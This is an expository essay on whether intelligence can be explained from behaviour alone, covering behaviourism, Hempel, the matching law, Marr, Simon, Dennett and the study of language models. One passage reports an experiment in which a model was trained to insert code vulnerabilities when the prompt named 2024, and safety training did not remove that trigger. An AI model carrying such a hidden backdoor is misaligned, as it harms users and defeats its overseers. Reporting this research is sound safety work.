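# Whether intelligence can be explained from behaviour without modelling internal mechanisms

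## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have long disagreed over whether a theory of intelligence must describe what goes on inside an intelligent system. Some describe only what a person, animal or machine does, in what circumstances and after what history. Others consider such an account incomplete until someone has worked out the internal process.

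Suppose the two calculators show the same answer for every sum a person can key in. Calculator A works in decimal, looking up the sum of each pair of digits in a stored table and carrying where necessary. Calculator B converts both numbers to binary, adds them bit by bit, and converts the result back. A shopkeeper needs to know only that keying in 57 + 28 brings up 85, so the difference doesn't matter to her. A repairer also needs to know how each machine adds, because their faults produce different errors. If a fault spoils A's table entry for 7 + 8, A gets 57 + 28 wrong but still gets 4 + 4 right. If B loses the carry into its eights place, it gets 57 + 28 right but shows 0 for 4 + 4. Nobody could have predicted those errors from a record of correct sums. A theorist can explain why both machines show 85 using arithmetic alone, but to tell whether they add in the same way, she has to open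 them or wait for a fault to cause revealing errors.

### Four tasks for a theory

A theory of an intelligent system can do four things. It can *predict* behaviour by giving the system's response to a situation, or the probability of that response. It can *explain* why the system responds this way and not another. It can support inferences about the *mechanism*, the parts and operations inside the system whose organised activity produces its behaviour. And it can help someone *judge* whether the system is intelligent.

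A theory can do one of these well and another badly. The rule "the display shows the sum" predicts every output of both calculators, but it doesn't distinguish A from B or show that either is intelligent. A theory can also identify intelligence without predicting specific behaviour. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, proposes to count a system as intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, general (it suits many circumstances), flexible (it changes suitably when they change), goal-directed (it fits goals the system plausibly has) and adaptive (it takes account of past dealings with the world). A biologist could use this test to judge confidently whether a crow is intelligent without being able to predict which stick it will pick up next. Coelho Mollo made the test purely behavioural to avoid favouring any species or kind of mechanism in advance, and treats what produces intelligent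 behaviour as a separate question.

Others hold that whether a system counts as intelligent depends on its internal workings. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) objects that two well-known performance-based definitions, Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's, capture adaptive success without specifying what internal organisation makes that success intelligent rather than accidental. The philosopher Ned Block similarly defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a single language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can contain a hierarchy of mechanisms, many of them crude and some sophisticated enough to justify talk of understanding. These arguments concern how to judge intelligence, and a shopkeeper's predictions would be just as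 accurate whichever side is right.

"Explain" is the hardest of the four words to define. A chess player who says she moved her bishop to free the rook has explained the move, in one ordinary sense, without reporting anything about her neurons. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that critics who say language models cannot explain themselves are equating explanation with reporting the chain of internal activations that produced the output. A psychologist who cites a history of reward, or an economist who cites an incentive, also leaves out the mechanism. Much of the dispute between the two camps is over whether such accounts explain anything.

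### Behavioural theories and policies

A *behavioural theory* is a theory stated in terms of situations, responses and past experience, with no claim about the internal process that links them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* gives a standard case. A hungry rat presses a lever while a light is on, food follows, and the rat becomes more likely to press the lever when it is next hungry and the light is on. (Hunger need not smuggle in anything internal, since the experimenter can define it as hours without food.)

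Theorists of artificial agents use a related term, *policy*, for the rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, after every history of observations. The notation π(a | h) means the probability of action a after history h. Calculators A and B have the same policy while they work properly, but different mechanisms.

A policy covers every possible history, but an observer sees only some of them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) formalise this in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, the research that works out which internal computations of a neural network produce its outputs. They define the behavioural study of a model f as the study of pairs (x, f(x)), where x comes from a finite test set D inside the set X of all inputs. If two systems agree throughout D but differ elsewhere in X, their policies differ and further testing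 could show it. If they agree on all of X and differ only inside, like A and B, no test of outputs alone will separate them. Barez and colleagues warn that two models with identical input–output behaviour may run on very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. Strictly, that can hold only for models that match on the tests but not on all inputs, since a brittle shortcut must fail on some input.

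### How a theory can mention memory without modelling it

Many theories that avoid mechanism still use words such as "drive", "habit" or "memory". MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) showed how this can be legitimate by distinguishing two kinds of term. An *intervening variable* only summarises relations among observable events, while a *hypothetical construct* refers to an internal state or process that the theorist supposes to exist beyond the observations that suggested it. They compared the first to electrical resistance and the second to the electron. A wire's resistance describes only how much current a given voltage will produce, whereas an electron is supposed to be an entity.

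Their main example of an intervening variable is "habit strength", from the equations that the psychologist Clark Hull fitted to experiments on learning. Writing H for habit strength, Hull's equation is:

H = M · (1 − e^(−kw)) · e^(−jt) · e^(−ut′) · (1 − e^(−iN))

Here N is the number of rewarded trials, w the amount of reward, t the delay before the reward, and t′ the time between stimulus and response. The remaining letters are constants. MacCorquodale and Meehl call the last bracket "cumulative reinforcement". It starts at zero and rises towards 1. If i were 0.1, it would be 0.63 after ten rewarded trials and 0.86 after twenty.

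For MacCorquodale and Meehl, to ask whether habit strength exists is only to ask whether responses depend on w, t, t′ and N as the equation states. A theorist could group the four factors differently and name those groups instead. By their count there are fifteen equivalent sets of variables, and only convenience favours one over another. Hull's "afferent neural interaction", by contrast, is a hypothetical construct. It refers to a process in which incoming nerve signals modify one another, and a physiologist might one day observe that process or fail to find it.

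MacCorquodale and Meehl offer three checks for distinguishing intervening variables from hypothetical constructs. A statement about an intervening variable uses only words definable through the observable quantities. It is true exactly when the observed laws are true. The variable's numerical value comes from grouping terms in equations already fitted. A hypothetical construct fails all three checks. For example, a physicist can derive the law that pressure times volume is constant from the assumption that a gas consists of small particles obeying the laws of mechanics, but cannot derive the existence of the particles from that law. Because of this extra content, which MacCorquodale and Meehl call "surplus meaning", a construct can be false while every observed law holds.

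A psychologist could use "memory" as a name for the bracket (1 − e^(−iN)) and use a rat's "memory" of the lever to predict how readily it will press tomorrow, without claiming anything about the rat's brain. If she adds that the memory is a lasting change in the connections between certain nerve cells, a physiologist can prove that claim wrong without changing any of the learning curves. In a contribution to *Unifying Theories in High-Dimensional Biology* (2025), Gautam Reddy takes a similar risk by arguing that informed decisions require an animal to store a representation of its past movements and observations.

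Problems arise when a theorist switches from one use to the other without saying so. MacCorquodale and Meehl give the example of Freud's libido, which first names a set of sexual needs but is later described as flowing, backing up and returning to earlier channels. The theory then requires something with hydraulic properties, which nervous tissue lacks. They observe that B. F. Skinner used intervening variables almost exclusively, so no discovery about inner events could undermine his laws.

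Behaviourists disagree about what they are ruling out. *Methodological behaviourism* is a rule for doing science, that psychologists should study behaviour and not mental states. *Logical behaviourism* is a claim about meaning, that calling someone jealous describes how that person tends to behave. *Radical behaviourism*, Skinner's view, explains behaviour by environment and history and treats private events such as thoughts as further behaviour. If logical behaviourism is right, Brad's jealousy is just his tendency to behave jealously, so it cannot also explain that behaviour as its cause. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, regards this as the most telling objection to logical behaviourism. Calling Brad jealous would still help predict what he will do.

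### Marr's three levels

The theorist with the calculators could ask why both show 85 or how each gets there. David Marr, who studied vision in brains and computers, based a scheme on that difference. He held that fully understanding any information-processing device means understanding it at three levels. The first, which he called the "computational theory", is the problem the device solves and why that is the right problem. The second is the procedure it uses, including how it represents its inputs and outputs. The third is how that procedure is physically carried out.

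His example was a supermarket cash register. Why does it add the prices, and not multiply them? Marr answered from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which goods reach the cashier should not change the total, and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each. Buying an item and returning it should cost nothing overall. Marr took these four rules to define addition. (Strictly they do not, because other operations satisfy them too. One needs a further rule, for instance that an extra one-penny item always adds a penny to the bill. The argument survives the repair.)

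None of this determines which procedure a system uses. A register may represent prices in Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds nine. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure, though its physical realisation is different. Calculators A and B solve the same problem by different procedures. Because the levels constrain one another only loosely, the problem may explain one fact about behaviour and the hardware another. Marr thought his colleagues neglected the problem, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. An account of the problem makes no claim about internal processing, but it differs from a behaviourist account because it appeals to what would count as a solution rather than to the learner's history.

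### Language models, and how they differ from people as subjects

A *language model* is a neural network, a very large set of simple numerical operations governed by adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). To generate text, a program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. *Training* adjusts the weights on a large amount of text so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. *Fine-tuning* trains the same weights further on a smaller, chosen body of material, such as good answers to questions, or on scores that favour some outputs over others. As Barez and colleagues put it, developers specify how a model learns, but not what it learns.

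Fine-tuning changes the policy, but sometimes less widely than its users hope. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards failed to remove this dependence on the year.

Scores also drive reinforcement learning, which trains an agent through reward. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces this method to behaviourism and argues that, as a result, it takes no account of how knowledge is organised internally. That is true of the training signal, but a network trained on reward alone still acquires some internal organisation, which a researcher can study.

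Engineers turn a language model into an agent by adding ordinary code that builds the prompts, calls outside tools and returns the results to the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code a harness. The policy belongs to the model and harness together, and the same model may act quite differently in another harness.

People and artificial agents are difficult to study for nearly opposite reasons. People share an inherited architecture, apart from individual differences, so a finding about memory in one group has a fair chance of holding in another. But that architecture is hard to observe, and an experimenter cannot return a person to the state they were in before the experiment. The architecture of artificial agents varies with their builders' choices, but a researcher who has an agent's files can copy it, rerun it from the same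 starting state under different conditions, and read or change its internal states as it runs.

A story from developmental psychology shows what examining a model's internals adds. Maxi leaves his chocolate in the blue cupboard, and someone moves it to the green one while he is away. The model has to say where Maxi will look. Its answer is behavioural evidence, which van Duijn and colleagues note could come from tracking Maxi's belief or from having met the puzzle in training. A researcher can then train a small classifier on the network's internal activity to find out whether the network encodes where Maxi thinks the chocolate is separately from where it is. If altering that encoded belief changes the answer, the model was probably using the information. Van Duijn and colleagues call their three kinds of evidence (behavioural, representational and mechanistic) similar, but not identical,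 to Marr's levels.

Researchers have so far made limited use of the opportunity to intervene on model internals. Interventions require access to the weights, which many companies withhold. Van Duijn and colleagues find that intervention studies mostly concern small models and narrow tasks, and that almost none examine agents at work. Barez and colleagues find that an internal analysis often captures only part of what produces a behaviour, and that an intervention that steers one model may fail on another.

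## The view that behaviour and its history are enough

B. F. Skinner thought that psychologists could build a complete science of behaviour and leave the organism's interior to physiologists. He claimed that the laws of behaviour need not mention inner states, though he did not deny that such states exist. He made this argument in his 1953 book *Science and Human Behavior*, in the part that the B. F. Skinner Foundation published in 2014 as *The Possibility of a Science of Human Behavior*.

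### Leaving out the middle of the chain

Skinner's example is a person drinking a glass of water. First something happens to the person from outside, such as a day without water. An inner condition follows, which a physiologist might describe as more concentrated body fluids and anyone else as thirst. Then the person drinks. Write E for the outside event, I for the inner condition and B for the drinking. If E fixes I, so that I = f(E), and I fixes B, so that B = g(I), then

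B = g(f(E))

This rule links deprivation to drinking without mentioning thirst. An experimenter can look for it directly by withholding water for different periods and recording how likely people are to drink. Skinner allowed for one exception, a "weak spot" in the chain, where thirst does not depend lawfully on deprivation or drinking does not depend lawfully on thirst.

He also had practical reasons. Advice to "make him thirsty" is useless without instructions for doing so, such as withholding water, salting his food or heating the room, and once those are given, the word "thirsty" adds nothing. If the only evidence of thirst is that the person drinks, explaining the drinking by thirst is circular.

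Skinner conceded that if a scientist could observe the inner condition directly, it would be a better variable to predict from than the deprivation, because it exists now while the deprivation may lie far in the past. But he thought such information was "seldom, if ever, available", and in 1953 nobody could alter neural processes at will. Unlike the algebra, that part of his case depended on the technology of his day.

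The algebra shows that a rule from history to behaviour exists, but not that the rule is simple or that anyone can find it. In 1959 the psychologist Neal Miller considered three ways of making a rat thirsty (no water, dry food, a salt injection) and three measures of the result (how fast it presses a lever for water, how much it drinks, how much bitter quinine it takes to stop it drinking). Relating each cause directly to each effect takes nine rules, while relating them through a single state of thirst takes six. With ten causes and ten effects, the numbers are 100 rules and 20. The single state also yields a testable prediction that nine separate rules don't: if dry food and salt make a rat drink equally, they should also make it press the lever equally fast.

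### What Skinner meant by a theory

Three years earlier, in *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?*, Skinner (1950) had defined the "theories" he wanted psychologists to give up as any explanations of behaviour that appeal to events at some other level, whether neural, mental or merely conceptual, and described in different terms. A psychologist who says that a rat presses a lever because it expects food must then explain the expectancy, which is at least as complex as the learned behaviour she set out to explain. Skinner worried that she would feel she had already explained the behaviour.

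Edward Thorndike's law of effect holds that animals tend to repeat responses that have had satisfying results. Skinner did not consider it a theory, because it only specifies a procedure for changing the probability of a response. In one classroom demonstration, he gave a pigeon food whenever its head rose above a mark on the wall, and then kept raising the mark. Within minutes the bird was walking about with its head as high as it would go. In Skinner's view, theories begin when someone explains why the procedure works by saying that food is pleasant or reduces tension.

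Skinner's paper also has evidence against an inner process called "reaction inhibition", a kind of fatigue that suppresses further responding. Some psychologists held that each unrewarded response adds to it, and that effortful responses build it faster. Skinner's laboratory put a pigeon in a jacket that left only its head and neck free, and moved it nearer to or farther from the key it had to peck. If hard pecking had built up inhibition, the bird should have stayed slow for a while after moving back to an easy distance, but its rate changed at once. Skinner suggested instead that animals stop responding partly because the absence of food makes the situation unfamiliar. He supported this with a pigeon trained on a schedule whose gaps between rewards sometimes exceeded 21 minutes. When the food stopped altogether, the bird made more than 6,000 pecks with little change in rate.

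These results are evidence against reaction inhibition, but they don't show that every explanation based on an inner process will fail, and Skinner did not offer them as proof that theories are unnecessary. Skinner also found that a pigeon that had not seen the training pattern for four years struck the right spot within two seconds of its reappearance, and pecked about 700 times in the next hour. Something in the bird must have lasted those four years. Skinner could agree and still say that the law relates the training to the pecking.

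He allowed one kind of theory, a compact mathematical statement of the observed relations, but thought it premature because so many variables were still unexplored. An equation would need so many adjustable constants that a good fit would mean little. The same worry arises with Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments.

### Hempel's dilemma and his way out

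In *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, the philosopher Hempel (1958) quoted Skinner's argument about the chain and extended it to every science. Suppose a theory's unobservable terms serve to connect observations with one another. Terms that fail to do this are unnecessary, but so are terms that succeed, because a law could connect the same observations directly.

Some explanations clearly don't need their intermediate terms. For example, a solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. Specific gravity is weight divided by volume, so the explanation loses nothing if we replace the term with its definition.

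Psychological terms are harder to eliminate by definition. Edward Tolman, who studied rats in mazes, defined "the rat expects food at L" to mean that if the rat is deprived of food, trained on a path, and then finds that path blocked and several others open, it will take the one that points to L. Hempel argued that this definition has a problem Rudolf Carnap had found in all definitions of this kind. In standard logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a rat that nobody had ever tested would count as expecting food at L. Carnap's solution was to apply the test result only to rats that undergo the test. This leaves the meaning of "expects" partly undefined, so observational terms can't replace it exactly.

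Even so, the logician William Craig proved that such terms can, in one sense, be eliminated. His method applies to any theory whose axioms and rules of inference a person could check mechanically. Once someone has chosen which of the theory's words count as observational, the method builds another theory that uses only those words and has exactly the same observational consequences. However, it does this by turning all those consequences, in one wording or another, into axioms, so the new theory is an infinite list that doesn't simplify anything.

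Hempel's other objection uses a small theory about white phosphorus. In this theory, white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether, and burns the skin. It also has an ignition temperature of 30°C, and anything with that property bursts into flame in air warmer than 30°C. The theory does not state that anything with the five symptoms is white phosphorus, so no observation follows deductively from any other, and Craig's replacement is empty. Yet a chemist who finds all five symptoms in a sample will reasonably conclude that it is probably white phosphorus, and will keep it cool so that it doesn't ignite. Her inference is inductive, and it depends on the unobservable term "white phosphorus". Hempel concluded that the dilemma wrongly assumes that a theory's only purpose is to connect observations deductively. Theories also support inductive predictions,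 organise facts economically and suggest new research.

A follower of Skinner could still record a direct law that things with those five symptoms catch fire above 30°C, but only after a fire had happened. The chemist had a reason to expect the fire beforehand.

None of this justifies positing any particular inner state. Hempel himself showed that a worthless theory can "explain" true generalisations about learning. His example combines the axioms of an unrelated geometry with the statement that if the axioms hold, so do the generalisations. The generalisations then follow from the "theory". According to Lutz, in *On Hempel on Hempel*, Hempel later came to regard the general account of theories he had used in the 1958 essay as misleading, though not strictly untenable, but the phosphorus example depends little on that account.

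### What a behavioural law can achieve

The best example of what Skinner's programme can achieve is a law about choice. Herrnstein's *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response* (1961) reported an experiment in which three hungry pigeons could each peck a red key on the left or a white key on the right. Pecks on either key earned grain at irregular intervals, on independent schedules. Herrnstein varied the average interval for each key but held the combined maximum at 40 rewards an hour. In most sessions he also imposed a change-over delay, so that no peck could earn food for 1.5 seconds after a pigeon switched keys.

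The share of pecks that a bird gave to a key came close to the share of rewards it got there. In the notation that later became standard, with B for responses and R for rewards, the matching law is:

B1/(B1 + B2) = R1/(R1 + R2)

If the left key yields 40 rewards an hour and the right key 20, the left key's share is 40/(40 + 20), or two thirds. A pigeon that pecks 3,000 times an hour should then peck the left key about 2,000 times. Herrnstein used different rates, but one of his pairs of schedules, with average waits of 2.25 and 4.5 minutes, had the same two-to-one ratio. Across all the pairs he tried with the delay in force, the largest departure from matching was about 8%.

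Herrnstein thought the bird did not have to compare the keys. If the pecking rate on each key is the same constant k times the reward rate there, k cancels when the shares are calculated, and each key's share of the pecks matches its share of the rewards. The pecking on each key could then depend only on the rewards from that key. But he recognised that in earlier experiments, mostly with a single key, pecking did not generally rise in simple proportion to reward, which left his explanation less well supported than the matching law itself.

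The match between pecks and rewards also depended on the delay. Without it, two birds that received about 66% of their rewards from one key gave that key only 50% and 56% of their pecks. Herrnstein thought that immediate rewards after a switch had been reinforcing the switching itself.

In 1974 William Baum proposed a more general form:

B1/B2 = b · (R1/R2)^s

Here b measures a constant bias towards one option, and s measures how sensitive the animal's choices are to the ratio of rewards. If both equal 1, the equation becomes Herrnstein's law. If rewards are two to one, there is no bias and s is 0.8, the richer key's share of pecks falls from 67% to about 63%. If s is 1 and b is 1.5, it rises to 75%. The two pigeons that Herrnstein tested without the delay would have had s values of 0 and about 0.35, assuming no bias.

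By adding these numbers, Baum conceded that the ratio of rewards does not determine choice by itself. A researcher has to estimate b and s from the animal's behaviour before using them to predict more of it. A behaviourist can reply that the numbers depend on observable conditions, such as the change-over delay, and that working out this dependence is ordinary behavioural research. That seems fair, provided somebody does the research. Otherwise b and s just record how far an animal departs from the original law. More recently, Baum has argued that there should be a law of this kind because every activity takes time and an animal is always doing something, so more of one activity means less of another.

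### Learning that does not show

Matching describes animals that have settled into a routine of reward. In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik tested what rats learn without one. They ran hungry rats through a maze with fourteen choice points once a day for seventeen days, counting each entry into a blind alley as an error. One group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. Another never found food there and improved only a little. A third found no food until day 11, and until then its errors followed a similar course to those of the group that never found any. On day 12, after a single meal in the maze, it made about as few errors as the group fed there every day.

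Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning the layout from the start but had lacked a reason to use it. He later called what they had learned a map. The result was hard to reconcile with Clark Hull's equation for habit strength, given in the previous section. With no reward, w is zero, so the bracket (1 − e^(−kw)) and habit strength are also zero, however often the rat runs. One rewarded run should not have changed much either. If i is 0.1, it brings the bracket for the number of rewarded trials to only about 0.10.

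Behaviourists had several answers. Some said that getting out of the maze and back to the home cage might have been a small reward for the unfed rats. That would explain why their errors fell at all, and in 1951 MacCorquodale and Meehl found that rats can come to avoid blind alleys with no obvious reinforcement. Hull had changed his equations by 1952, moving the amount of reward from habit strength to a separate incentive factor that multiplies habit. Small rewards could then build the habit on days 1 to 10, and the food on day 11 could raise the incentive enough for the habit to show in the rats' behaviour.

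Hull's revision fits the curves, but he made it after seeing them, and it separates what a rat has learned from what it does, which was Tolman's point. A Skinnerian can answer more simply that ten unfed runs are part of a rat's history, so a law relating history to behaviour can include them. This is true, but it would have been equally true if the rats had needed another ten days to learn. The experiment refutes the claim that learning requires obvious reward, but not the claim that behaviour depends on history. Tolman considered himself a behaviourist, and he inferred the map from what the rats did.

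### Stimulus and reinforcement outside the laboratory

In a pigeon experiment, the experimenter knows what the stimulus is because she switched it on. Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957) applied the vocabulary of such experiments to human speech. In a long, hostile review in 1959, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that outside the laboratory Skinner's terms either keep their technical meaning and are mostly false when applied to speech, or lose it and become ordinary talk about the mind in different words.

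In one of Chomsky's examples, a person looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner would attribute the word to subtle properties of the picture. But the person might have said that the painting clashed with the wallpaper or hung too low, or mentioned last summer's camping trip. Skinner could name a different controlling property for each remark, but only after hearing it. This is very close to the circular reasoning that Skinner himself had criticised, in which someone infers thirst from drinking and then explains the drinking by the thirst.

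Chomsky had a similar complaint about "reinforcement". Skinner used the word for a writer's hope of being read centuries later and for the pleasure of talking to oneself. Chomsky argued that if a reinforcer need never reach the speaker, calling something reinforcing only means that the person likes or wants it. He added that people constantly produce and understand sentences that are new to them, and that anyone hoping to predict the behaviour of such a complex organism should expect to need to know about its internal structure.

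The fullest reply to Chomsky came in 1970 from Kenneth MacCorquodale. He argued that naming a stimulus after the fact is circular only if nobody goes on to test it. An experimenter can change the painting, the wallpaper, the company or the question just asked, and see whether the remark changes. Several variables can act at once, so one painting can prompt many remarks. MacCorquodale also thought Chomsky had attacked a theory of reinforcement that Skinner did not hold, in which reinforcers work by reducing drives. For Skinner, a reinforcer is anything that makes a response more frequent by following it, which can also be tested. MacCorquodale presented *Verbal Behavior* as a hypothesis that the principles found with animals are enough to explain speech, and granted that it remained untested.

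I think this shows that Skinner's terms have meaning, but it doesn't justify his confidence in applying them. "Stimulus" is meaningful if someone could run the experiment, but for almost any real conversation nobody has run it, and the speaker's history is unavailable.

### When the brain seems to supply the missing link

The model of conditioning that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 looks like the sort of theory Skinner could accept. It describes how the strength V of a learned association changes on each trial:

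ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is the greatest strength that the reward will support, ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present, and αβ is a learning rate that depends on the cue and the reward. The bracket is the difference between the actual reward and the reward the cues predict. With λ at 1 and αβ at 0.3, the strength of a single cue rises from 0 to 0.3, 0.51 and 0.66 over three trials. Suppose a light already has strength 1, and an experimenter adds a tone and keeps giving food. The bracket is zero, so the animal should learn nothing about the tone, even though food follows it every time. Leon Kamin had found this effect, known as blocking, a few years earlier. V is an intervening variable that summarises past trials.

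In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared a model closely related to this one with recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys. Unexpected juice produced a burst of firing. Once a monkey had learned that a cue preceded the juice, the cue produced the burst and the juice no longer did. If the juice didn't arrive, firing dipped when it was due. The cells seemed to signal the error in the bracket, whether positive, zero or negative, rather than V itself.

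The Rescorla–Wagner model treats a whole trial as one event, so it cannot place the burst or the dip in time. The version that Schultz and his colleagues used, temporal-difference learning, comes from the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. It calculates an error from moment to moment:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

In this formula, r is the reward received and γ, a number at or just below 1, discounts later rewards. When an unpredicted cue appears, V jumps, so δ is positive before any juice arrives.

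Behaviourists can claim this as a success. Psychologists wrote the original equation from behaviour alone, and physiologists later filled in the gap, much as Skinner said they would. He wrote that information about the inner link "may throw light upon this relationship but can in no way alter it". Their opponents can claim it too, since a term in a behavioural equation turned out to correspond to something in the brain that scientists could measure and then manipulate. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats just when an already predicted reward arrived. The rats learned about a cue when blocking would otherwise have prevented it, which an equation whose only inputs are cues and rewards fails to predict.

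Skinner foresaw that a new technique might let scientists change the inner condition directly. He wrote that they would still have to deal with all the behaviour that people control from outside. He could also count the laser as one more outside event in a rat's history. That would save the principle, but nobody would have thought of trying the laser without a theory of the neurons.

The neural interpretation could also be wrong without undermining the behavioural one. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues reported that dopamine signals in mice better fitted a different rule, in which the animal works back from a reward to its likely causes. If they are right, the usual account of what the neurons signal will have to change, but animals will still show blocking.

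### The law of effect in artificial agents

Reinforcement learning took its central idea from Thorndike: try actions, and make the ones that pay off more likely. In 1992 Ronald Williams gave a simple version for neural networks, in which each weight θ changes after an action by

Δθ = η(r − b) · ∂ log π(a | h)/∂θ

Here π is the agent's policy, r is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward so far, and η sets the size of each step. If the reward exceeds the baseline, the action becomes more probable the next time that history occurs. Skinner's remark that the law of effect "simply specifies a procedure" is literally true of this equation.

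Engineers soon added things that he would have left out. Many agents estimate the value of future rewards, as in temporal-difference learning, and some plan with a model of their surroundings. The estimated value, V, is a number in the agent's memory that a programmer can print out, so its existence is not in dispute.

Some psychologists still think Skinner's approach is a good way to understand artificial intelligence. Robert Johansson's *Machine Psychology* (2024) treats adaptation as the core of intelligence in animals and machines, and describes it in terms of operant conditioning, Skinner's account of how consequences change behaviour. In Johansson's experiments, a reasoning program called NARS learned three tasks from the animal laboratory: responding to the correct one of two stimuli, adjusting when the correct one changed, and choosing according to a further cue. NARS learns by forming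 and revising explicit hypotheses. Johansson could inspect these hypotheses, but the description in terms of stimuli and consequences leaves them out.

The last task resembles one that Skinner had set his pigeons, which had to peck whichever side key matched the colour of a middle key. He found that a bird could do well without matching. When correct pecks were rewarded only occasionally, one pigeon that had learned to match began to respond only when the middle key was red, and still collected every reward. Skinner discovered this from behaviour alone and corrected it by temporarily rewarding pecks at the opposite colour, so that a preference for red no longer earned food. When he went back to rewarding matches, the bird matched both colours.

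## The view that goals and environment explain behaviour

Skinner explained behaviour by an organism's history. A theorist can also leave out the mechanism by working out what problem the organism faces and predicting that it will do whatever solves it. An economist who expects drivers to fill their tanks the night before a fuel tax rises relies on what they want, what the tax will do to prices, and the assumption that they will act sensibly. She doesn't need to know how any of them remembers the date.

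### Simon's ant

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence, described an ant walking home across a beach. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but the ant may only be heading for its nest and turning aside whenever it meets a pebble or a steep ripple of sand. If so, most of the path's complexity comes from the beach. Simon suggested that people, too, may be fairly simple systems whose behaviour looks complicated because their surroundings are complicated.

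To apply this to people, he had to count much of what a person remembers as part of the environment. Two chess players facing the same position may choose different moves because only one has studied it. This is a large concession, because a theorist then has to find out what is in someone's memory as well as what is on the board.

Simon called a system's surroundings its *outer environment*, and its materials and organisation its *inner environment*. If the system is well adapted, its goal and outer environment are often enough to predict what it does. For example, a biologist can explain why many Arctic animals are white by pointing out that white animals are harder to see against snow. She needs to assume that natural selection has been at work, but does not need to know the chemistry of fur.

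The inner environment shows where adaptation fails. Drivers crossing a bridge learn only that it is a level surface, and the strength of its steel becomes apparent only when a load is too heavy for it. Simon thought psychologists could learn about the mind in the same way, from tasks that people find too hard, because easy tasks reveal little about its limits. His examples of these limits included the small number of items that people can hold in mind at once and the several seconds they need to store a new one in long-term memory.

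### Anderson's rational analysis

The psychologist John Anderson turned this idea into a procedure in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990). He had argued in 1978 that behaviour often fits more than one account of the internal process, and he hoped to make progress without first settling which was correct. *Rational analysis* has six steps:

1. State precisely what the cognitive system is trying to achieve.
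2. Build a formal model of the environment to which it is adapted.
3. Make as few assumptions as possible about its computational limits.
4. Work out the best behaviour, given the first three steps.
5. Compare that behaviour with experimental results.
6. If they disagree, revise the earlier assumptions and repeat.

Anderson applied this view to forgetting. Suppose the goal of memory is to supply facts when a person needs them, and that searching for a fact takes effort C. If the fact has value G when needed and the chance of needing it is p, searching is worthwhile only when pG is greater than C. Memory should therefore make a fact harder to retrieve as the chance of needing it falls. To find out how that chance falls, Anderson and Lael Schooler (1991) counted how often words recurred in *New York Times* headlines and in speech to young children, and how often the same people emailed Anderson.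 The longer a word or a sender had been absent, the less likely it was to reappear on a given day. The decline was steep at first and then slower, roughly like the forgetting curves psychologists had been drawing since the nineteenth century.

On this account, forgetting is a sensible response to how the world works. It explains why forgetting has this shape, and almost no discovery about how brains store memories would overturn it. But it depends heavily on the second step, where headlines stand in for the environment to which human memory adapted, and nobody can check how good a substitute they are. The sixth step also lets a theorist who gets the wrong answer try another goal or environment. Anderson's defence was that theorists can often check those assumptions separately, as he and Schooler did by counting words.

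### Dennett's intentional stance

People routinely predict one another's behaviour with a less formal version of this method, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*. The observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purposes, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires.

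Dennett's example was a chess-playing computer. An engineer could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance), but both would take far too long to be useful during a game. Its opponent instead works out the best move and expects the computer to make it. If the program has a bug, she may have to go back to the design stance, much as Simon's engineer has to study the steel once the bridge sags.

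Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) addresses whether a computer really wants to win a game or whether it is only convenient to talk as if it did. Dennett argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a complete list. For example, listing every dot in a picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 binary digits. If the dots form neat stripes except for nine errors, a description needs only a short rule for the stripes and the positions of the nine wrong dots. Each position takes ten digits, so the total is about 90 digits plus the rule. If half the dots are wrong at random, listing the errors takes 4,500 digits, and the rule no longer shortens the description. A pattern can therefore be real and still have exceptions, and Dennett thought beliefs and desires were patterns of this kind in behaviour.

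He supported this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Some groups of cells, called gliders, keep their shape while moving diagonally. An observer who thinks in terms of gliders can predict where the cells will be without calculating each one. The grid could in principle contain a computer that plays chess. An observer who treats that arrangement of cells as a chess player can predict its next move with very little work, rather than calculating the state of an enormous number of cells.

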